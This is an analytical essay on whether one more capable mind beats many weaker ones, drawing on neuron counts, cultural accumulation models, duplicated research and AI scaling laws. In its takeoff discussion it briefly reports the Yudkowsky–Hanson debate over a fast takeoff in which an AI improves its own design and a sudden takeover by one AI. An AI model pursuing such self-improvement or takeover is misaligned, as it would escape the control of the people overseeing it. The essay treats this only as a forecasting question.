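Brain volume is a crude measure because some species pack their neurons much more densely than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimate the number of neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Their estimates include the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, which carries out much of the brain's reasoning and planning.

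| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but nearly 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Humans have almost three times as many neurons in the cortex as elephants or chimpanzees. The figures for the great apes are partly extrapolated from other primates. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

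This somewhat supports the view that size matters a great deal, because a human brain looks like an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain. But the number of cortical neurons doesn't reliably rank species by how well they think either. Using a different counting method, Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. Pilot whales have no hands and live in water, so their lack of technology is weak evidence of how well they think.

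Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared how well different groups of non-human primates did on laboratory tests of cognition. Overall brain size predicted performance better than measures that corrected for body size. Among close relatives with otherwise similar brains, larger brains therefore seem to go with greater ability. But the tests only rank species, so we can't use them to work out how many monkeys would match the ability of one ape.

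Schoenemann's chapter on the evolution of the human brain draws on more than 150 fossil specimens to describe a roughly threefold increase in brain volume among human ancestors and their relatives over about three million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and larger brains take longer to mature, so the increase must have brought some benefit that outweighed these disadvantages.

Yudkowsky also infers from this growth that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. If extra thinking had little value, a mutation that let a brain do the same thinking with less tissue would have led evolution to shrink the brain, just as a household with bright enough rooms spends less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Human ancestors' brains grew instead. This is a reasonable argument against sharply diminishing returns, but the returns here are surviving offspring,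 and the algorithms changed along with brain size. Yudkowsky himself concludes that the record provides very little evidence about the returns to enlarging a brain without changing its design.

### Brain size among humans

Comparing people holds brain design roughly constant. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies, with more than 8,000 participants in total, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. A second meta-analysis led by Pietschnig in 2022, with more than 26,000 participants, found the same correlation. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a reasoning test among 13,608 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

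At a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. People whose brains are one standard deviation, or about a tenth, larger than average would score 3.6 IQ points above average, on average. A chimpanzee's brain is about seven standard deviations smaller than the human average. Extrapolating this relationship would give a person with a brain that size an IQ in the mid-70s, but chimpanzees fall far short of such a person in language and abstract reasoning. Either the relationship is much steeper outside the human range, or chimpanzee brains differ from human brains in something besides size.

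People's brains vary too little in size for the weak correlation to refute Yudkowsky's claim. Even with an exponent of 1.43, a brain 10 per cent larger would produce only about 15 per cent more output. That difference would be very hard to detect among scientists, whose output differs many times over for reasons such as training, health and luck. A positive correlation doesn't confirm the claim either, because childhood nutrition may affect both brain size and test scores, and test scores don't measure discoveries. Yudkowsky's own example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more than twice the work of an average scientist. His brain was roughly ordinary in size, so volume was not the main reason he was exceptional.

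### How much of the gap is culture?

The most serious objection to the chimpanzee argument is that it compares one chimpanzee with one human who has inherited the work of thousands of generations. Someone who grew up alone in a forest would not invent calculus, and would probably not invent the bow.

Hanson made the objection in a live debate in 2011, which he and Yudkowsky include in their book. He thought the obvious explanation for faster human growth was the ability to transmit culture, and he doubted that chimpanzees lag far behind in individual reasoning. Like most animals, they lack the social instincts to take instruction and work together. He imagined giving a group of people somewhat better brains and leaving them isolated in a forest, and he expected existing society to still outcompete them because it has much more accumulated knowledge.

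The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected much of the evidence for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one experiment he discusses, chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half took the same tests. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone else, the children did about twice as well. Toddlers are far from their adult abilities, so the result shows where the human advantage first appears, not how large it becomes. Henrich also describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861, in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers had modern human brains, but they did not know how to prepare a local plant safely and could not work it out themselves.

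Yudkowsky replies that access to human culture has not turned any ape into a scientist. In the 2011 debate he cited Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up some of what researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi's achievements were remarkable for an ape, but he did no scientific research. Hanson answered that most animals cannot be raised to do anything in human society, because they never evolved the instincts for it.

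Both can be right, since science seems to need both an able brain and a large stock of inherited knowledge. If a human without culture and an ape surrounded by it both invent almost nothing, we can't sensibly divide the credit between brains and culture. In that case, the gap between a chimpanzee and a working scientist overstates what the difference in brains would achieve alone.

### What evolution selected for

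Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. If it had selected them for making technology all along, they would presumably have been much better at it, and the step to humans would have looked smaller. AI developers select for useful work at every stage, so Christiano expected AI to pass through many intermediate levels of usefulness without a similar jump.

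*Hard Takeoff* partly anticipates this. It suggests that a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, may have helped set humans apart, and accepts that, if so, AI development would not show the same discontinuity.

The best reply to Christiano is that evolution did not select humans for most of what they now do, either. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, notes that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, though none of these has a straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. General ability evidently appeared as a by-product of selection for something else. Christiano's argument still holds if evolution selected for learning from others, because skill at learning helps with almost any later task. It is weaker if general problem-solving can appear suddenly even in a system that its developers are training for other purposes.

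Human and chimpanzee brains may also differ in organisation, which is a further difficulty for the argument from size. Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million repeating units, and stresses how little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. If he is right, more units of the same kind could explain much of the difference between them. Yudkowsky agrees that large jumps are possible but disagrees about the cause. He argues that evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to make a human, the path from that ancestor to modern humans would have been much shorter. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guesses at a chain of improvements in which modelling other individuals led to self-modelling, then to language, and then to political competition that rewarded wit.

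Neuroscientists have not settled whether human intelligence comes mainly from the brain's size or from its organisation. If size matters more, the human case suggests that an AI developer could get a large jump in capability by running the same design on more chips. If organisation matters more, it suggests that such a jump would come from a better design, which a small project might find before a large one.

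### How learning from others can pass a threshold

The cultural explanation has to account for how a modest difference between two species could produce such different histories. A simple model shows how. Suppose a population knows K useful techniques, such as how to build a certain trap. The next generation learns a fraction p of them, and the rest die with their owners. Each generation also invents i techniques from scratch. Because techniques can be combined, it makes g further inventions for every technique it already knows. The next generation's stock is

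K′ = (p + g)K + i

If p + g is below 1, losses eventually balance inventions, and the stock settles at i / (1 − p − g). If p + g is above 1, the stock keeps growing.

If g = 0.05, every 20 known techniques lead to one new one per generation. A population that passes on 90 per cent of what it knows then has p + g = 0.95, and its stock never exceeds 20 times i. A population that passes on 96 per cent has p + g = 1.01, and after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, its stock is roughly 2 million times i. Its members are no better at inventing and only slightly better at learning, but they end up with about 100,000 times as many techniques as the first population. Anyone who compared the two populations then, without knowing their history, would greatly overestimate the difference between individuals.

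*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* illustrates the same mathematics with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom caused to split. At k = 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. The team reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes.

A larger group can also pass the threshold. Suppose n people try to learn each technique, each with a chance q of mastering it, and the technique survives if at least one succeeds. Its chance of surviving is then p = 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.2, ten learners retain 89 per cent of techniques and twenty retain 99 per cent. With g still at 0.05, the group of ten stagnates while the group of twenty accumulates knowledge. Near the threshold, doubling the size of the group therefore far more than doubles what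 it eventually knows, even though no individual has become more capable.

This weakens the claim that no number of chimpanzees would be enough. Even with q as low as 0.01, about 300 learners in close contact would pass the threshold. If chimpanzees had even a small chance of learning each technique, a large enough group could accumulate knowledge, though perhaps very slowly. If q is exactly zero, no group is large enough. Chimpanzees may have no chance of learning linear algebra, but an experiment could not easily distinguish zero from a very small chance.

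### An AI that starts with human knowledge

An AI trained on human books and websites starts with a stock of knowledge already above the threshold. Humans have already taken the step from stagnation to accumulation, so the AI can't repeat it, but it can pass knowledge on more reliably. If copying makes p equal to 1 and g stays at 0.05, growth in the model rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent per generation. This fivefold acceleration would matter enormously, but it is a much smaller change than the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. Any further acceleration would have to come from a higher g, meaning more, faster or better researchers.

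Yudkowsky considered this objection in his 2013 report and argued both sides. On one side, humans may be barely over the threshold, since they communicate through speech and writing and cannot transfer a complete skill, while an AI could make thousands of copies of its best researcher, all sharing their thoughts. On the other, the first 1 per cent of the ability to share knowledge might be worth more than the remaining 99. Yudkowsky then asks why the printing press brought larger gains than writing or speech had, if what mattered was crossing the threshold. His question has some force, but in the model's terms printing also raised g, by letting more people combine more ideas, so the gains from printing don't show that another threshold lies ahead.

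In the 2011 debate, Hanson accepted that one change in the brain might have made culture possible, and asked how many more changes of that kind remain. He thought a sudden takeover by one AI would require a whole series of them, while Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough. The human record is not enough to settle this, because it contains only one example.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives a reason to think that no comparable gap lies above humans. People can already describe the limits of machines far beyond anything they can build, such as how much computing a structure surrounding a star could do over the star's lifetime. A chimpanzee has no such understanding of human technology. Yudkowsky had granted that every future technology people can imagine seems within human understanding, but he did not count this as strong evidence. People could hardly imagine a technology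 they couldn't understand, so any example they think of will seem comprehensible. They can also calculate how much a machine could compute without knowing what it would discover.

The analogy also overstates how isolated an AI would be. A comment under *Surprised by Brains* points out that useful genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees could not copy the improvements in the human brain, which could spread only as humans spread. Yudkowsky replied that people could not install an AI's improved mental algorithms in their own heads either. But rival developers could install them in their own AI systems if the method leaked and the systems were similar enough.

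### A claim about ability, without an exponent

Even after these objections, it is plausible that some problems require a minimum ability, and that a more capable AI could solve problems that no practical number of weaker ones could. Human history gives at least one example, even if culture explains a large part of it. The example is almost no evidence about the effect of running more copies of the same AI, because in the threshold model extra copies of an adequate learner can also have a disproportionate effect.

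Comparing chimpanzees with humans also gives no value of α for innovation. The neuron counts give a ratio of sizes, but there is no ratio of discoveries to set against it, because chimpanzees have made no scientific discoveries and humans made theirs with inherited knowledge. How AI models improve with size is a separate question with its own measurements.

Yudkowsky's guesses imply a wide range of exponents. His view of researchers with smaller brains implies an exponent of at least 1.43 if their outputs add up. In *Hard Takeoff*, he supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power might make a moderately sophisticated AI only ten times as fast at improving things, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25. He still expected a fast takeoff, because he thought the AI would use even that tenfold gain to improve its own design.

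## How much research is duplicated when researchers work separately?

Duplicated work complicates both analogies because it may make small firms look more inventive than they are and may explain part of the advantage that Yudkowsky saw in large brains. In both cases, we don't know u, the fraction of separate groups' findings that are distinct. A simple model can show roughly how low u could fall and how much merging the groups could gain.

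### A model with 100 directions

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising directions, each with one discovery that a researcher can find by exploring that direction for a year. If 100 researchers each choose a direction at random, each has a 0.99 probability of missing a given direction, so the probability that they all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. On average they cover 63 directions, and the other 37 choices are repeats.

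If the same hundred people work in ten firms of ten, each firm sends its members in different directions but doesn't know the other firms' plans. A firm misses a given direction with probability 0.9, and all ten miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so together they cover about 65 of the 100 directions on average. Coordination within firms barely helps, because most of the overlap is between firms. A coordinated group of a hundred covers all 100 directions, 54 per cent more than the ten firms and 58 per cent more than the hundred individuals.

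The gain from coordination depends on how crowded the field is:

| Researchers | Directions covered by random choice | Directions covered by a coordinated group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 50 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 1.58 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 100 | 1.15 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 100 | 1.01 |

Coordination adds little when there are far fewer researchers than research directions, because they rarely choose the same one, or when there are far more, because they cover almost every direction anyway. It helps most when the two numbers are equal, where coordinated researchers cover about 1.58 times as many directions as researchers who each choose at random.

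Separate groups can cover far fewer directions than they would by choosing at random. If all ten firms read the same papers and rank the directions in the same order, they all explore the same ten directions, while a coordinated group would explore 100. With k equal firms, a coordinated group can cover at most k times as many directions, because the separate firms together always cover at least as much as one of them.

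Ending duplication can make α appear to exceed 1 only when the firms merge. In this model, a coordinated group of 20 covers twice as many directions as a group of ten, so α is exactly 1 until the group has 100 members, and 0 after that. If the ten randomly choosing firms share the credit for their 65 discoveries, each has 6.5. The merged firm is ten times the size of one of these firms and makes about 15 times as many discoveries, which looks like an exponent of 1.19. But it can't repeat this gain by growing tenfold again, because it has no duplication left to remove.

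The merger may not be worthwhile if large groups have other disadvantages. At α = 0.8, the ten firms' u of 0.65 is just above the break-even point of 0.63, so they would stay about 3 per cent ahead of the merged firm.

### How often do researchers find the same thing?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Critics said the list was vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The sociologist Robert Merton had assembled 264 cases by 1961, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the rule. Brooke writes in the *London Review of Books* that Merton thought that when a discovery has only one discoverer, others would usually have made it if the first person had not published.

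Merton also used these cases to compare great scientists with ordinary ones. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argued that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many scientists of varying talent to make them all. On this view, a genius is worth a large but finite number of other scientists. This differs from Yudkowsky's claim that no number of chimpanzees could match a human, but Merton compared only people who could already do science.

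Lists of famous cases show that duplication happens, but not how common it is, because nobody counted the discoveries that had only one discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. The most careful comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, so duplicated work is easy to spot.

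Journals require these teams to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each result confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases where a second team had deposited its own structure before the first team's became public, so neither could have copied the other. They found 1,611 such races from 1999 to 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. Subtracting one winner per race leaves about 2.5 per cent of all projects that repeated a structure another team was about to publish.

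A rate of 2.5 per cent is far below the 37 per cent of repeats in the crowded version of the 100-directions model. If researchers chose directions at random, it would mean about 20 open directions for every researcher, and perfect coordination would add less than 3 per cent to the number of discoveries. But the measure misses teams that gave up before depositing anything, and it counts a race only if both teams finished within months of each other. Hill and Stein separately studied teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to go from data to deposit than teams whose rivals published after both had deposited. They often added structures or more analysis of what the protein does, so some of their effort still produced something new.

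Other studies find low rates too, though they measure different things. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, 63 per cent said that someone had published their result first at least once in their career. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy uses that figure to estimate a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. Painter and colleagues studied 3,488 technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and came into lasting use. For 5.6 per cent of the terms, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year, although some of those papers shared an author.

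Bikard wrote an algorithm that finds "idea twins" by looking for two papers that later authors repeatedly cite together, inside the same brackets. Clancy reports that it found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million biomedical papers in PubMed. That count would suggest a rate well below 0.1 per cent, but the algorithm can only detect pairs that other papers cite often enough and whose citing papers are available in full. It is therefore better for finding examples than for estimating how common they are. Many of the pairs it found appeared back to back in the same journal issue.

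Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States patent office held a proceeding to decide who had invented something first when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, while inventors filed millions of successful applications, a rate of about 0.02 per cent. A looser measure counts patents that examiners later cited when they rejected someone else's application as not new. Clancy uses it to estimate that inventors reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions over a decade, but he puts little weight on the figure. Inventors who search the records first and find their invention already patented don't apply, and some who do apply may have adapted a patent they already knew about.

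### Important discoveries attract more rivals

An average over all projects probably understates duplication on the most valuable problems, because more researchers choose to work on problems that are obviously valuable. In an earlier draft of the protein study, papers on structures that several teams had found independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group.

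Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 or 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. For an important idea with a 10 per cent chance each year, it is 12 per cent. So if a large research group had never existed, others would probably have made its most important findings but missed many of its minor ones.

We can add crowding to the 100-directions model. Suppose ten of the directions look especially good, and half of the hundred researchers choose at random among those ten while the rest choose at random among the other 90. Together they cover nearly all of the ten popular directions but only about 39 of the others, so the total falls from 63 to about 48. A coordinated group would cover all 100 by assigning one researcher to each.

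Crowding can also reduce the quality of the work. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves it but is more likely to be beaten by a rival. The most promising projects draw the most rivals, so scientists rush them the most. They report that their evidence from structural biology supports this.

### Why rivals race for the same discovery

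Researchers may knowingly repeat each other's work. The first laboratory to make a discovery gets the patent or the credit, even if society gets the discovery only a month sooner than it would have from another laboratory.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models this as a race between identical firms. Each firm pays for a chance of finishing early, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Loury found that too many firms enter and that each spends too much, because it ignores how its spending lowers the other firms' chances. For example, suppose a discovery is worth $100 million on the day someone makes it, and money loses 5 per cent of its value for each year of waiting. A laboratory costs $5 million to set up and takes five years on average to make the discovery, with the same chance of success at every moment.

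| Laboratories | Average wait | Expected value of discovery | Total cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | $80.0 million | $5 million | $75.0 million |
| 2 | 2.5 years | $88.9 million | $10 million | $78.9 million |
| 3 | 20 months | $92.3 million | $15 million | $77.3 million |
| 19 | 3 months | $98.7 million | $95 million | $3.7 million |

An owner who controlled every laboratory and received the full value would set up two laboratories. Independent laboratories keep entering until there are 19, because each still expects to win slightly more than the $5 million it spends. The last 17 together cost $85 million and add less than $10 million of value. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz also studied such races in 1980 and showed that free entry can produce the wrong number of parallel teams as rivals' spending uses up the profits.

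A single owner isn't always better, though, because inventors rarely receive the full value of what they discover. If the winner in the example gets only $20 million and the public gets the rest, three rival laboratories enter, while a single owner sets up just one. The three rivals then produce a net value to society of $77.3 million, slightly more than the single owner's $75 million.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) argues that rivals also tend to choose methods that are too similar. Suppose two laboratories each have a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem and split the prize if both succeed. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 50 per cent. If one switches to an unrelated, equally good method, that chance rises to 75 per cent. But the laboratory that switches raises its expected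 share of the prize only from 25 to 37.5 per cent, because its rival gains just as much. If switching costs a fifth of the prize, neither laboratory will switch, although a single owner of both would have one of them do so.

*The road not taken*, a more recent theoretical article, reaches a similar conclusion for process innovation. In a large class of models where firms sell identical goods, the market always invests too little in the variety of approaches.

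Most of these models assume that the winner takes everything. That is roughly true of patents, but Hill and Stein found that scientists who lose a race still do fairly well. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner, or about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total. Scientists greatly overestimate both the chance of losing and its effect on citations. The 822 structural biologists surveyed estimated a 27 per cent chance that a rival would publish first once they had submitted a paper, but the measured figure was about 3 per cent. They also expected losing to reduce their citations by 59 per cent. These exaggerated fears give scientists a reason to keep their plans secret, which makes accidental duplication more likely.

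### When a second attempt is worth paying for

The 100-directions model assumes that anyone who explores a direction finds what is there, but in practice researchers sometimes miss things. Merton pointed out that we know which scientists made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. If a funder paid for only one team per problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", the problem might go unsolved. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that, because failed attempts are missing from counts of multiple discoveries, those counts understate how much research effort overlaps.

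If each researcher has only a 50 per cent chance of finding what is in a direction, and researchers exploring the same direction succeed or fail independently, a coordinated group of a hundred makes 50 discoveries on average, while a hundred who choose at random make 39. Coordination then gains 27 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when success is certain. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the gain is only 5 per cent. Duplication therefore wastes the most effort on routine problems that any competent researcher would solve, and much less on hard ones.

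Parallel work also helps when nobody knows which design will be best. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that a developer should then start several designs, learn from the cheap early stages, and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stages begin. Suppose each design has an even chance of being worth $300 million or $100 million, and a $10 million prototype reveals which. One prototype gives an expected value of $200 million. The second adds $50 million, the third $25 million and the fourth $12.5 million, so all four are worth building. A fifth would add only $6.25 million, which is less than it costs. Merton had a similar calculation in mind when he asked how much redundancy in science is best, though he did not work it out.

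A duplicate discovery can also confirm the first. In 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden University deposited structures of the same pair of linked proteins one week apart. Irvine published first, in *Science*. The Leiden team, which had used a partly different method, then reported that the proteins' positions were essentially identical in the two structures. Merton added that scientists overlook some discoveries completely when they first appear, so a second discoverer gives them another chance to enter the field.

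The partition argument implies that one company can get all of these benefits too, and can stop when further attempts are no longer worth the cost. But the company has to pay for work that may look wasteful, and the second team is a useful check only if it doesn't inherit the first team's assumptions.

### How shared results can mislead a whole field

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in papers from 2007 and 2010 that sharing every result immediately can sometimes make a scientific field less likely to find the truth. In his computer model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. In each round, everyone tests the method that currently looks better to them, sees the results of the scientists they are connected to, and updates their beliefs.

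Suppose the new method is better, but its first few tests go badly by chance. If everyone sees those results, they may all return to the old method. Nobody then tests the new one, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, the bad results spread slowly, and some people are still testing the new method when better results arrive. In Zollman's simulations, the less connected groups reached the right answer more often but took longer to do so.

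*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) uses research on stomach ulcers as an example. For decades, most doctors blamed excess acid. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial theory almost stopped. A few dissenters continued it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that groups with different methods, organised in partly independent clusters, are less likely to settle on a wrong answer too early. They expect the same of groups of AI agents.

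In 2017 the philosophers Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings and found that limited communication helped only when the problem was especially hard to learn about, for instance because there were few scientists, each test was small, or the two methods were almost equally good. In other cases, scientists who shared everything did about as well as those who shared less, and reached the answer sooner.

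The ulcer case doesn't settle the matter either. People remember it because the dissenters were right, but a field that protects every unpopular theory will also spend years on many wrong ones. The problem in Zollman's model is that everyone stops testing the better method. A research director can prevent this without hiding any results, by paying one team to continue. So the model supports keeping some researchers on unpopular approaches, but only weakly supports splitting research between organisations that don't communicate.

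### Secrecy and similar thinking

Separate groups can duplicate each other's work because they don't know what the others are doing, or because they think alike. A merger removes the first cause by letting everyone see everyone else's plans and results. It also removes the reason to race. A merger doesn't by itself make researchers think less alike, and it may make them think more alike if the merged organisation has one training programme, one set of tools and one committee that approves projects.

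Secrecy appears to cause some of the overlap. Since 2000, the US patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing. Before that, it kept them confidential until it granted the patent, which could take years. Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change, and found that earlier publication reduced the number of new applications overlapping with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Most of the overlap remained, so keeping applications confidential until grant was not its main cause. Secrecy may still explain more of the overlap than this, because even under the new rule inventors could not see each other's work for the first 18 months.

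Long separation can make groups' research less alike. During the First World War, scientists largely lost contact with colleagues on the other side, and the share of their citations that went to enemy countries' papers fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. This suggests that the separated scientists weren't mostly repeating each other's work, though military priorities may explain part of the drift. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. Around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had failed for 20 years to solve a problem, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

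These scientific communities had separate journals, teachers and traditions. Rival companies in one industry usually don't, since they hire from the same universities and read the same papers. If they keep their results secret, they may therefore repeat each other's work without developing different ways of thinking.

Even very able researchers can make less progress if they think alike. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. His point is about copies of an AI model, which share the same biases. Nobody can test the historical claim, but researchers with the same blind spot will all miss the same research directions, however many there are.

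The 100-directions model can show what a merger might do in such a case. Suppose each of the ten firms recognises only 40 of the 100 directions as worth exploring, and each firm's 40 are a different random selection. Each firm assigns its ten researchers to ten of the directions it recognises. Together the firms still explore 65 directions, because they overlook different ones. If they merge and pool what they recognise, they can identify 99 directions and explore them all. But if the merged firm recognises only the 40 directions that one of the original firms did, its hundred researchers make about 40 per cent fewer discoveries than the ten firms did separately, even with perfect coordination.

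## Does one larger AI model beat several smaller ones on the same computing budget?

A developer can train one AI design at several sizes, give one large model and several small ones the same amount of computing, and count the problems each side solves. Nobody can run this comparison with firms or brains. In most of these experiments, a single small model stands in for several by making many separate attempts at each problem. No attempt uses information from the others, whereas the members of a firm or of a team of AI agents communicate. The experiments therefore compare a more capable model with a larger number of independent attempts by a less capable one.

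### What scaling laws measure

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They found that loss fell smoothly as they used more computing:

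L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss and C is the computing used in training. Researchers call regularities of this kind neural scaling laws. The exponent is so small that ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on more parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used the same training computing as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, so a larger model can be worse than a smaller one trained on the same computing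 budget. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some developers have since trained small models on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because small models are cheaper to run.

Part of the loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann's formula separates this floor from the rest of the loss, which falls with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). If a developer balances parameters and text, the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so ten times the computing removes about 30 per cent of it. That return is better, but still diminishing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that slopes differ between experiments, so a scaling law describes a limited range and isn't a theorem.

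None of this gives a value for α, because loss measures prediction errors and α concerns discoveries. A mathematical proof contains many words that any model predicts easily and a few that decide whether the proof works, but the average loss gives them all equal weight. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their power laws imply diminishing returns, but warned that smooth change in the loss "can mask major qualitative improvements".

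### A thousand steps without a mistake

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^1000. Suppose also that someone can recognise a successful result at the end, so the model can start again as often as its budget allows.

| Error per step | Chance of finishing | Attempts needed for an even chance |
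|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | about 16,000 |
| 0.7% | 0.09% | about 780 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2 |

In the middle row, the error per step falls by 30 per cent, as much as the loss above the floor falls with ten times the training computing. Nobody has established that the two fall together. If they do, ten times the training computing would cut the number of attempts by a factor of 20.

If the more accurate of the models in the top and bottom rows costs ten times as much to run, its two attempts cost as much as 20 attempts by the cheaper model, which needs 16,000. The expensive model succeeds about 8,500 times as often per attempt, which corresponds to α = 3.9. But on a task of 100 steps, the cheaper model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the expensive one 90 per cent. The expensive model is then only 2.5 times as likely to succeed for ten times the cost, so α is 0.4. The two models break even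 at about 250 steps, with α below 1 on shorter tasks and above 1 on longer ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether larger models stay accurate for longer. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models came from two families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept an accurate total for many more turns. Pooling several answers from a model did not reproduce the gain from size. Even the best model had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns.

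Models in this experiment also made errors more often after seeing their own earlier mistakes, except for models that reasoned at length before answering. A constant error rate is therefore only a rough approximation. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that the task would take a human. He changed his mind in 2026, after analyses found that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether it does. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail early on the hard ones, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant.

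### How checking removes the advantage

The larger model wins the 1,000-step example because a single error spoils the rest of the work. Suppose instead that a perfect checker examines every step and the model repeats any step it gets wrong. The smaller model then needs about 1,010 tries at individual steps to finish the task, and the larger one about 1,001. The larger model saves less than 1 per cent of the tries but uses ten times as much computing on each.

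Voting can do almost as well when there is no perfect checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong step falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The smaller model would then finish the 1,000-step task 99.9 per cent of the time, producing only about 3,000 answers to individual steps. Without voting, it would need 16 million answers for an even chance of finishing the task.

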